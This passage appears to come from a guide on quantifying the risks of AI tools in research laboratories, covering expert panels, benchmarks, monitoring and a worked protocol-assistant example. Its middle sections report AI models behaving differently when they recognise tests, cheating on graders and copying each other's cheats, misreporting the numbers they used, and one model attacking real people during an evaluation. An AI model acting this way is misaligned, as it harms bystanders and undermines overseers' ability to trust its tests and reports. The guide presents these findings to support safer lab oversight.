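Asking more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, then even an unlimited number of them is worth fewer than

3.684 / 0.25 = 14.7

independent questions. A laboratory would learn more from a few questions about another tool.

Calleo also reanalysed 45 published studies. Design effects between 1.25 and 2 moved more than 5% of the weight in 29% to 44% of the studies, so the published weights in most of them would change little. Conclusions about individual experts are less secure, because they depend on the analyst's assumptions about how the questions are related.

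### A survey of 272 AI experts

Nobody yet knows the answers to most questions about the risks of AI. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. For 18 of them, the panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. With pragmatic countermeasures, the panel still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

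The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval reflects how precisely the study measured the panel's average opinion, not how accurate that opinion is. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and note that small changes in the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% threshold. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy, so two experts who both answered 15% may have been thinking of very different events.

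Even the outcome in 2030 will be a weak test of the panel's probabilities, because five years without a catastrophe would not show that they were wrong. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^18, or 15%. The panel's risks also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under at least two of them, and this could make it more likely that none causes a catastrophe.

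A laboratory can't use these figures as likelihoods for its own AI tools. The 21.5% refers to a catastrophe anywhere in the world, caused by any AI system, over five years, so it doesn't cover losses such as a spoiled batch or a ruined detector. Dividing the figure by the number of laboratories wouldn't help, because an agent that handles dangerous pathogens might contribute far more to the risk than a chatbot that formats tables. A laboratory's own risk also depends on things the survey did not cover, such as whether anyone checks the tools' drafts. A panel can still use the list of 24 risks to help it look for hazards.

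### Language models in place of experts

Experts are scarce and expensive, so SaferAI tried substituting language models for them in its work on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues had one model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and averaged the answers. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), compares simulated experts with nine human experts, who gave estimates for one risk model in two rounds with a discussion in between.

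The simulated experts' probabilities closely followed those of the humans. The two groups agreed less on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, where the humans also varied more among themselves. Overall, the simulated experts expected AI to increase the risk by less than the humans did, and the gap grew as the assumed AI became more capable. They were also less uncertain, and this combination is worrying if the estimates are for a safety decision.

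The direction of the error seems to depend on the task, so a laboratory couldn't fix it just by raising a model's estimates. In the radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues, the models' risk ratings were higher than the experts'.

Agreement with people is also weak evidence of accuracy. In another comparison by Murray and colleagues, the model's estimates closely matched the trends and reasoning of one of two human groups, but this does not show which group was right. They also tested the model's consistency by basing its estimates on two different benchmarks of similar skills, and the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. Consistent estimates can still be wrong by a factor of ten, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods that agree may both be wrong.

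Participants at a 2026 workshop reached a similar view, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They found it promising that simulated experts' estimates can correlate strongly with those of human experts or with known answers, but considered calibration an unresolved problem. For example, if three error rates are really 10%, 20% and 40%, and a model estimates them at 1%, 2% and 4%, the correlation is perfect but every estimate is ten times too low. The participants advised using language models within a structured procedure, as one would with human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a framework for testing such simulated panels and cites an earlier study in which a model's ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

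*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tests more directly whether models express their uncertainty accurately. The ranges the models gave contained the true value far less often than they should have. Larger models were more accurate, but longer reasoning did not consistently improve results. Web search made the already accurate models worse and helped the others only modestly. Newer models may do better, and a laboratory can check by giving a model the same questions as its expert panel and scoring both sets of answers.

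### How a laboratory can score its own panel

A laboratory can test its panel's forecasts of things it can count within weeks or months, such as the number of wrong quantities in the next 200 AI-drafted protocols or the number of robot runs that staff have to abort next month. It can't test an estimate that the robot will hit the detector once in 33 years. If the panel forecasts countable errors well, that is some reason to trust it on rare accidents, but the steel expert's mistake shows that skill does not always carry over.

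Before the counting starts, the coordinator should write down the exact question, the closing date, the version of the tool, the controls in place and the source of the answer. The coordinator also stores each panellist's private estimates with the panel's combined one. Someone who gave no estimate then determines the answer. For wrong quantities, that person checks all 200 drafts rather than relying on the errors reviewers noticed.

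If the supplier updates the model or the laboratory adds a control before the closing date, the coordinator should drop the question, just as the reef researchers dropped the one about turtles. Otherwise a panel would get a bad score when its warning led the laboratory to add a useful control.

Hemming and colleagues use three scores that a laboratory can calculate in a spreadsheet. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true answer. Width is the size of a range divided by the span from the lowest to the highest value in anyone's range. Error compares the best estimate b with the true answer x:

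error = |log₁₀((x + 1) / (b + 1))|.

Before using the formula, the analyst rescales both numbers so that the panel's lowest best estimate becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This makes questions with different units comparable.

Suppose a panellist expects 12 wrong quantities, with an 80% range from 5 to 30, and the true number is 20. The panel's best estimates run from 2 to 42, and its ranges together span 0 to 50. The panellist's range contains the true number, so it counts as a hit. Its width is 25/50 = 0.5. The rescaled best estimate is (12 − 2)/40 = 0.25 and the rescaled truth is (20 − 2)/40 = 0.45, so the error is log₁₀(1.45/1.25) = 0.06, where 0 is a perfect score. The analyst averages the widths and errors over all questions and considers them alongside the coverage, because a range as wide as 0 to 200 would always be a hit.

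Detecting overconfidence takes a fair number of questions. The table assumes that the questions are independent and that the laboratory suspects overconfidence when the number of hits is at or below the limit shown.

| Questions | Suspicious number of hits | Chance of wrongly suspecting a panel whose 80% ranges are right | Chance of detecting a panel whose 80% ranges are right only 60% of the time |
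|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 3% | 37% |
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 3% | 58% |
| 40 | 27 or fewer | 4% | 87% |

A laboratory that asked five questions a quarter would have 20 results after a year and 40 after two. The questions, like seed questions, should cover different tools and tasks.

If the panel's 80% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, the analyst can widen future ranges, by a factor of about 1.5 if the errors roughly follow a normal distribution. The laboratory should also compare the panel's best estimates with a simple alternative, such as last quarter's count. If the panel's estimates are no more accurate, the laboratory should use the alternative and save the panel's time for questions with no past records.

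## Whether test results predict how an AI tool behaves in use

A chatbot that gets four of 200 test drafts wrong has a measured error rate of 2%. Some analysts consider this the best evidence available because it comes from the tool itself rather than from someone's opinion of it. Others object that the test conditions will not recur, because by next year the supplier will have changed the model, and staff will read its drafts less carefully and ask it for different things. A confidence interval doesn't settle the disagreement, because it accounts for chance in the choice of test drafts but not for changes in the tool or the people who use it.

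### Two laboratory safety benchmarks

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety. The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 written scenarios. In the hazard identification test, the model reads a scenario and lists what could go wrong. Its score depends on how much of a reference list its answer covers.

The best model answered 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model reached 70% on hazard identification. The models were better at naming the most common hazards (70% on average) than at naming the ways people might carry out the procedure improperly (53%). They also tended to focus on one dramatic hazard and leave out others.

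GPT-4o-mini, a small model that wrote long lists, had the top score for hazard identification, 67.85%. When the researchers required each model to list exactly three, five or ten hazards, the larger GPT-4o scored higher. A laboratory that chose a model by the original score would therefore have been selecting partly for longer lists.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can plan safely from what a robot sees. Cameras on the robot's head, torso and wrists recorded 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about these tasks. They also had to list the unsafe factors in each scene, explain the danger, and write a plan or, in the most dangerous cases, refuse the task. The safety score is the average of ten measures of this second part.

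| | Multiple choice | Safety score | High-risk tasks rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0% | 87.3 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4% | 53.7 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1% | 52.6 | 22.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2% | 51.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2% | 41.7 | 28.6% |

Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the same multiple-choice score, but their safety scores differed by almost ten points, so an exam is a poor way to choose a model that will control equipment. The models also gave little attention to transparent glassware, which is a serious weakness in a laboratory.

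Part of the grading is doubtful. GPT-4o judged whether plans were workable and safe, and it gave its own plans 78.4 out of 100, although only 32.9% of them matched the experts' plans. The human participants' plans scored 88.4, and 85.4% of them matched. A laboratory that uses a model to grade test results should have a person regrade a sample.

Neither benchmark covers models released in late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and these may well do much better. The older results are still useful as a list of weaknesses to test for.

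### From a benchmark error to an accident

The risk that a model's errors will cause an accident depends on how often the laboratory's work includes the kind of task the model gets wrong, whether a reviewer notices the error, and whether a physical safeguard works. A benchmark safety score of 53.7 therefore doesn't mean that 46% of robot runs would end badly.

The mix of tasks is the easiest to correct for. Suppose that a tool gets 1% of simple dilutions wrong and 12% of conversions between units. A test with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 6.5%. If conversions make up only 5% of the laboratory's requests, the rate to expect is

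0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 12% = 1.55%.

The correction can also go the other way, for instance if a group works mostly with reagents that a benchmark hardly covers.

The other two can be estimated in the same chain. Suppose that 25 of a laboratory's 500 drafts a year involve a serious hazard and that the tool leaves out the necessary precaution in 30% of those. A reviewer misses 15% of the omissions, and a safeguard such as a temperature cut-off fails to prevent harm in one case in 20. The expected number of accidents is

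25 × 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.056 a year,

or about one in 18 years.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for the safety of self-driving laboratories, argues that benchmark failures are the reason to build safeguards outside the model, and that a model that reliably made safe decisions would not need them. Benchmark failures are a good reason to build these safeguards, but a good score is not enough reason to leave them out, because it can't show that the model will stay reliable. In the example, removing the cut-off would make accidents 20 times as frequent whatever the tool's error rate.

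### A test that did predict real use

The best evidence that tests can predict behaviour comes from a supplier. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take recent real conversations with an existing model, delete its last answer and have the new model write that answer instead. They count how often the new answers contain any of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool, and count again in real use after the release.

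The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the forecast is 2%, the true rate has about an even chance of being between 1.3% and 3%. The worst forecasts were off by a factor of about ten. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method was right 92% of the time about whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

This supports trusting test results, with two reservations. The replayed conversations came from the same kind of users who would later use the model, which is rarely true of a published benchmark. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, which excludes the rarest accidents.

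A laboratory can copy the procedure on a small scale. It saves staff requests from last quarter and the corrected drafts, runs the requests through the new model and counts the errors. If 500 requests produced no errors, the laboratory could conclude only that the error rate is probably below 0.6%, but that figure would apply to its own work.

### Model updates

A measured error rate applies to one version of a model. OpenAI used the previous model's rates to forecast the next model's, and these forecasts were clearly worse than the replays for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Newer versions aren't always better. Zhou and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was worse than Gemini 1.5 Flash at predicting the consequences of hazards.

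Changing a tool's prompt or camera can affect its behaviour, even if the model stays the same. When Sun and colleagues removed the written safety rules from their instructions to the models, safety performance fell substantially. Lower image resolution made the models miss hazard symbols and glassware. A laboratory should therefore treat a tool with a new prompt or camera as a new version.

The laboratory should also retest the tool whenever it changes, using the same tasks for both versions. Suppose the old version gets four of 200 tasks wrong and the new one gets 11 wrong. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in this direction would occur about 6% of the time, so the totals leave some doubt about whether the new version is worse. Comparing the results task by task can give stronger evidence. If the new version fails eight tasks that the old one got right, and corrects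 one that the old one got wrong, eight of the nine changes are for the worse. A split at least that bad would occur only 2% of the time if the versions were equally good.

Suppliers sometimes change a hosted model without much notice, and the California subcommittee worried that laboratories can't keep a copy. If the answers to a short weekly test of 20 fixed requests suddenly change, a full retest is due, though the weekly test won't measure the error rate.

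Old results still carry some information after an update, so the laboratory can discount them instead of throwing them away. Suppose that the old version made four errors in 200 drafts and the new one has made three in 50. If each old draft counts as a quarter of a new one, the old record shrinks to one error in 50, and the combined estimate is

(1 + 3) / (50 + 50) = 4%.

The estimate would be 2.8% if the old drafts counted fully and 6% if they were ignored. The choice of a quarter is a judgement. If the laboratory would make the same decision at either figure, it needn't argue about how much to discount the old drafts. Otherwise, it should check more drafts from the new version.

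### Automation bias

Testing an AI tool alone can't reveal automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. This bias was a cause of the highest-ranked failure in the radiotherapy analysis by Nair and colleagues.

There is little evidence from research laboratories. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, Zhou and colleagues found that over 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and that more than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at least three out of five. The survey measured trust at one moment, so it can't show whether these researchers check the suggestions less than they used to or whether their trust is misplaced.

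The possible effect is large, though. In the earlier example, the tool left out 30% of the necessary precautions and the laboratory expected 0.056 accidents a year. Suppose that an update cuts the omissions to 5% and the reviewer, impressed, stops reading. The expected number is then

25 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.063 a year.

A tool that is six times better has left the laboratory slightly worse off.

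A laboratory can check whether reviewers stay attentive after it adopts the tool by continuing to plant errors in drafts, say four a month, and varying the kind of error. Suppose that reviewers miss four of 24 planted errors in the first half of the year and 11 of 24 in the second. A rise at least that large would occur only about 3% of the time if their attention hadn't changed, so the laboratory has good reason to act.

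Reviewers should know that somebody plants errors. Knowing this probably makes them read more carefully, so the measured miss rate holds only as long as the planting continues. If they start missing more errors, the laboratory can give each person fewer drafts to read, or have them work out the critical quantities before seeing the tool's answer.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Changing supplier may not avoid the problem, since Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as Constantin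 reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 found signs that this awareness had affected a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that the company gave little indication of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

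Models may behave better in tests than in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that supports this concern. In a task that tempts a model to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covers a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

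Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved the results, and telling it a false purpose for the test made them worse. The effect of knowing the purpose may partly reconcile the two findings, because the line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

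A model can also mistake real life for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. A laboratory agent that rehearses each program in a simulator before running it on the robot could conceivably make the same mistake.

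If test results can err in either direction, no fixed correction will work. The problem is probably small for drafting tools, because a model that can't convert units will fail whether or not it recognises a test. It is more serious for agents that can decide to bypass a check. The best remedy is to test with real requests. GPT-5.2 identified 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for genuine conversations, but it identified almost 100% of conventional test items as tests.

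The laboratory should also compare an agent's reports with the instrument records. The numbers Fable 5.2 reported using sometimes differed slightly from those in its code, and peralice at first mistook these cases for errors by the grader.

### Errors that coincide or spread

An average error rate doesn't show whether errors occur one at a time or all together. Suppose five copies of an agent each prepare one plate, and each has a 2% chance of spoiling it. The expected loss is 0.1 plates whether or not the failures are independent. The chance of losing all five plates is about one in 300 million if the failures are independent, but 2% if the copies share a flaw and always fail together.

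The same problem weakens checks by other models. If three independent copies answer a question and the laboratory takes the majority's answer, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%.

If the copies always make the same mistakes, the chance that all of them are wrong is still 2%. Using models from different suppliers may help less than a laboratory would hope, because Zhou and colleagues saw similar failures across models. Ordinary software that recalculates the quantities is a better second check, because its faults are largely unrelated to the model's.

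Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could cheat on a task to pass an automatic check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although such agents rarely cheated alone. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

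In a laboratory, the automatic check might be a simulation that a robot program has to pass. One agent might find a way to satisfy the simulator without fixing the program, and others could copy it from the shared record. Testing a single agent would give a low failure rate and would not reveal this danger.

Two other reports suggest that how far cheating spreads between agents depends on the setting. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a collection of code and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, which is compatible with a copying rate of up to 1.5% for that tool and that cheat. No run removed it either, so an agent can't be relied on to remove another's cheat. Mawer thinks the danger comes from the rules for accepting work, not from the code that agents can see. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other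 agents told on them*, reports on 100 Gemini agents working on mathematical problems. A trick for fooling the grader spread in 27 minutes. Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% of the agents did, and about a quarter reported the cheating.

A laboratory that runs several agents should therefore test them as a team, and accept their work on the basis of checks that the agents can't see. If the laboratory finds a cheat, it would be safer to start again with fresh agents, because clearing the shared record isn't enough. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had only seen an empty record. People also need a way to pause the whole team at once, because a trick can spread within half an hour.

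### Watching the error rate after adoption

Once staff use the tool, their own requests become the test, and someone keeps checking a random sample of the drafts in full.

The sample can include more of the dangerous work, as long as the analyst corrects for this. Suppose that 50 of 500 drafts involve hazardous chemicals. The laboratory checks all 50 and finds two errors, then checks 50 of the other 450 and finds one. Simply adding the samples gives 3/100, or 3%. But the one error among the ordinary drafts stands for about nine, so the better estimate is

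(2 + 9) / 500 = 2.2%.

A laboratory can use a running count to detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose the tests gave an error rate of 2% and the laboratory wants to know if the rate in use reaches 6%. The count starts at zero. Each wrong draft in the random sample adds 24 points and each correct one subtracts one point, but the count never goes below zero. A count of 72 raises the alarm.

For example, an error raises the count to 24, and ten correct drafts lower it to 14. A second error raises it to 38, and five correct drafts lower it to 33. A third error raises it to 57, and two correct drafts lower it to 55. A fourth error raises it to 79 and sets off the alarm. Four errors in 21 drafts would be very unusual for a tool with an error rate of 2%.

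If errors are independent, the alarm takes the following number of checked drafts on average.

| True error rate | Checked drafts before an alarm | Time at 20 checked drafts a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,300 | almost ten years |
| 6% | 110 | five and a half months |
| 10% | 48 | two and a half months |

A false alarm about once in ten years is easy to tolerate, but five and a half months is a long time to use a tool that has become three times worse. Checking 40 drafts a month would halve the delay and double the frequency of false alarms. A lower alarm level would also shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. The running count mainly protects against changes that nobody noticed. After a known update, the laboratory should retest the tool at once and restart the count.

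The laboratory should set the alarm level, and decide how it will respond to an alarm, before it starts counting. Otherwise staff may be tempted to explain away the fourth error. A sensible rule is that a second person checks every draft until someone has found the cause. For an agent that controls instruments, the rule might be that a person must approve each run. A single collision, or a single case of an agent bypassing a safety check, is reason enough to stop, whatever the count.

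## A worked analysis of an AI protocol assistant

In this example, a laboratory uses an AI assistant that drafts 2,000 protocols a year, and a scientist reviews each draft before anyone carries it out. The laboratory and all its figures are invented, but the studies used for comparison are real.

The main risk is that a draft contains a dangerous quantity error, the reviewer misses it, and the experiment injures someone. Before collecting data, the laboratory defines a quantity error as an amount or concentration of a hazardous substance that is wrong by a factor of two or more, and an injury as harm that needs medical treatment. The tests and the panel have to use the same definitions, because a looser definition of an error would give a higher error rate but a lower chance of injury per error.

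The laboratory also decides in advance that it will accept the assistant only if there is at most a 10% chance that the true injury rate is above 0.1 a year, or one injury every ten years.

### How often a draft is wrong

A panel of six estimates the error rate privately, discusses it and estimates again. Its pooled estimate is about 1%, probably between 0.2% and 2.4%. The analyst expresses this as a Beta(2, 198) prior, which is equivalent to observing two errors in 200 drafts.

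A chemist who is not on the panel then checks every quantity in 400 randomly chosen drafts and finds two errors. The posterior is Beta(4, 596), with a mean of

(2 + 2) / (200 + 400) = 0.67%

and a 90% interval from about 0.2% to 1.3%. On their own, the tests would give 0.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.06% to 1.8%. The panel's opinion mainly makes the very low rates less plausible. Touzet and colleagues consider this way of combining expert judgement with limited test results the natural one for AI risk, because the laboratory can repeat it whenever new results come in.

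### How often the reviewer misses an error

The laboratory plants 30 quantity errors in drafts, and its reviewers miss six. With a flat prior, the posterior for the miss rate is Beta(7, 25), which has a mean of 22% and a 90% interval from 11% to 35%.

This estimate depends on which errors the laboratory plants. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested how well AI systems found errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Almost every system found more blatant errors than subtle ones, and even the better systems caught only 57–73% of the subtlest. People probably show the same pattern, so a laboratory that plants only tenfold errors will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

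The best errors to seed are mistakes people have really made. The benchmark in *LabCompiler* (2026) includes 259 flawed protocols from iGEM, a student competition in synthetic biology. Experts paired each one with a corrected version. The seeded errors should include missing steps as well as wrong numbers. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) made most of its errors by assuming something instead of asking the scientist. In one protocol it assumed that the balance didn't need zeroing, which could make every later weight wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends introducing one known change at a time and keeping a verified reference, so that nobody disputes the right answer later.

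A miss rate of 22% may be optimistic. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, gave eight physicists automatically generated radiotherapy plans with 40 planted errors in total. The physicists missed 13 of them, or 33%. They did worst on doses that were too high or too low, missing 75% of these errors, which are the closest equivalent to a wrong quantity. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, 45% of participants failed to spot a drug of the wrong strength or form.

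### How often an executed error injures someone

The laboratory has never recorded an injury from an AI-drafted protocol, so this probability comes from the panel alone. The panel members are asked, "If a quantity error has passed review and someone carries out the protocol, what is the chance of an injury?" The condition that the error has passed review matters because large errors are both more dangerous and easier to notice, so the errors that reviewers miss are probably milder than average.

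The panel's 90% interval runs from 0.3% to 10%. The analyst fits a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the probability follows a bell curve. Its median is √(0.003 × 0.10) = 1.7%. Its mean is 3.1%, because the high values pull the average up.

Outside data are of limited help. *A Methodology for Dynamic Assessment of Laboratory Safety by SEM-SD* notes that there is no authoritative database of laboratory accidents and near misses. Hospitals have a similar gap. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals’ Guidelines* models injected medicines using the same chain of an error, a second check and possible harm, and notes that there are few data on the actual effects of medication errors because researchers tend to report what could have happened.

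The best comparison comes from Canada, where laboratories must report exposures to dangerous pathogens and toxins. Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, counted 781 exposed people from 2016 to 2022, of whom 25 had a confirmed or suspected infection. That is 3.2%, almost the same as the panel's mean, but the match is a coincidence because the panel was asked about incidents rather than people, and 25 infections in 361 incidents is 6.9%. An exposure is also a later stage than an executed error, since many wrong quantities would never expose anyone. On the other hand, most of the exposed people received medical follow-up, which may have prevented infections. The Canadian figures therefore show only that the panel's range is not absurd.

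### Injuries a year

The expected number of errors that reach the bench is

2,000 × 0.0067 × 0.22 = 2.9 a year,

and the expected number of injuries is

2.9 × 0.031 = 0.09 a year.

The analyst runs a Monte Carlo simulation with the three distributions above to get the whole distribution of the injury rate. The mean is about 0.09 injuries a year, the median is about 0.04, and the 90% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.3. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one injury in 200 years to one in about three years.

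The product of the three means is a good check on the simulated mean. If they differ by more than random noise, the spreadsheet contains a mistake. The simulated mean typically varies by about 0.005 between runs of 1,000 rounds, and by about 0.0005 between runs of 100,000.

The mean is twice the median because a small share of the draws combine several high values. The laboratory needs the mean to calculate expected costs, but it needs the share of draws above 0.1 to check its limit. That share is 24%, so the assistant fails the test, although the mean and the median are both below 0.1.

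These figures describe the total risk, not the increase. If scientists who write protocols by hand make the same kind of error in 0.5% of them, and reviewers miss the same share of errors, the risk without the assistant was about 0.07 injuries a year and the assistant adds only 0.02. The laboratory in this example has no count of errors in protocols written by hand, so it judges the assistant on the total risk.

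### Where better evidence would help most

The simulation also shows which of the three estimates causes most of the uncertainty. On a log scale, the variances of the three factors add up.

| Estimate | Share of the variance | Ratio of upper to lower limit if this estimate were exact |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 18% | 40 |
| Miss rate | 8% | 50 |
| Chance of injury | 74% | 8 |

With all three uncertain, the upper limit of the 90% interval is about 60 times the lower one. Checking thousands more drafts could at best reduce that ratio to 40. Perfect knowledge of the injury probability would reduce it to eight. (The cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* come with a similar breakdown by risk factor.)

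People also make quantity errors, so the laboratory can use its years of notebooks and incident forms to estimate how often such errors cause injury, rather than wait for more injuries. Suppose a search finds 60 occasions when someone carried out a protocol with a hazardous quantity wrong by a factor of two or more, and nobody was hurt. Updating the panel's distribution with these 60 cases reduces the mean chance of injury from 3.1% to 1.1%. The expected number of injuries drops from 0.09 to 0.03 a year, and the chance of exceeding the limit drops from 24% to about 5%. A few days spent searching the records could therefore change the decision, which no realistic number of further draft checks would do.

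The search of the notebooks may miss errors that an AI tool might make but people rarely do, such as confusing milligrams with grams throughout a long protocol. These could be more dangerous than the errors in the notebooks, so the panel would have to judge how far the old cases apply.

The table can also understate the uncertainty in the miss rate, because it includes only the sampling error from planting 30 errors instead of thousands and assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones. The expected number of injuries is 0.18 a year if reviewers miss 45% of quantity errors, as in the hospital simulation, and 0.31 if they miss 75%, as the physicists did with wrong doses. Both figures are outside the range that sampling error in the laboratory's own test would suggest. The laboratory should plant errors that are harder to spot before it plants more of the same kind.

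### The result in a matrix

Each frequency band in the laboratory's risk matrix spans a factor of ten, and injuries that need medical treatment have their own row. The 90% interval covers parts of three cells in that row.

| Injuries a year | Matrix rating | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.01 | Low | 12% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | Medium | 63% |
| 0.1 to 1 | High | 24% |
| More than 1 | Very high | under 1% |

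A single mark in the medium cell would be the best guess, but it would have about a 37% chance of being wrong. Showing all three cells takes no more space and lets the laboratory's manager see that "high" is twice as likely as "low".

The rating also depends on where the borders between bands lie. Bands from 0.003 to 0.03 and from 0.03 to 0.3 would be just as wide and just as natural. The best guess would then fall in the band from 0.03 to 0.3, which would have a probability of 55%. If the laboratory rated that band high, the assistant's rating would rise from medium to high on the same evidence.

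The limit of 0.1 injuries a year is also a choice. The true rate has a 61% chance of exceeding 0.03 and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3, so the assistant would fail the stricter limit by a wide margin and pass the looser one without any new control. Because the choice of limit can change the result, the laboratory fixed its limit beforehand.

### Spoiled experiments and data leaks

The assistant's other risks take less work to analyse. Errors of all kinds in its drafts spoiled six experiments last year. The exact 95% interval for the yearly rate is 2.2 to 13, which covers most of one frequency band and the start of the next. The laboratory's own count is good enough here that it doesn't need a panel. At €400 per experiment, the expected loss is €2,400 a year, with an interval of about €900 to €5,200.

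The price per experiment deserves more attention than the count. A neuroscientist interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) feared that one AI mistake during surgery could cost ten hours of work and "the months that I had spent training this rat". If one spoiled experiment in 20 is of this kind and costs €20,000, the average loss per experiment rises from €400 to

0.95 × €400 + 0.05 × €20,000 = €1,380.

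The laboratory decides to accept the ordinary losses and to let scientists exclude irreplaceable samples from AI-drafted protocols.

Nobody has found a data leak in the 18 months since the assistant arrived. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3/1.5 = 2 leaks a year. That range runs from the lowest frequency band to the one that contains the spoiled experiments. The estimate also covers only leaks that somebody would have noticed, and a gene sequence pasted into the assistant leaves no trace in the laboratory. Another 18 months without a known leak would lower the upper bound to one a year, which would hardly help anyone decide.

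A rule is more useful here than a better estimate of the leak rate. The laboratory bans entering patients' data or unpublished sequences into the assistant unless the contract with the supplier covers them. The ban has few drawbacks, so it would be worth having at almost any leak rate.

### Adding a second reviewer

The obvious control for injuries is a second reviewer. If the second reviewer also misses 22% of errors, and the two reviewers' misses are independent, the expected number of injuries falls from 0.09 to

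0.09 × 0.22 = 0.02 a year.

But the two reviewers may overlook the same errors. Nuclear engineers have a simple way of describing this overlap, which Yang and Park (2026) explain in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. THERP is a method for predicting human error from 1983. If k is the chance that a later action fails on its own and a is the degree of dependence, the chance that it fails after an earlier action has failed is

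a + (1 − a) × k.

THERP sets a at 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. With k = 22%, these levels give the following results for the second reviewer.

| Dependence | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Errors reaching the bench a year | Injuries a year | Chance that the rate exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.6 | 0.020 | 3% |
| Low | 26% | 0.8 | 0.023 | 4% |
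| Moderate | 33% | 1.0 | 0.029 | 5% |
| High | 61% | 1.8 | 0.054 | 14% |
| Complete | 100% | 2.9 | 0.089 | 24% |

The laboratory meets its limit if the dependence between the two reviewers is moderate or lower, but does not meet it if the dependence is high. To meet the limit, the second reviewer has to catch at least about half of the errors that the first one missed.

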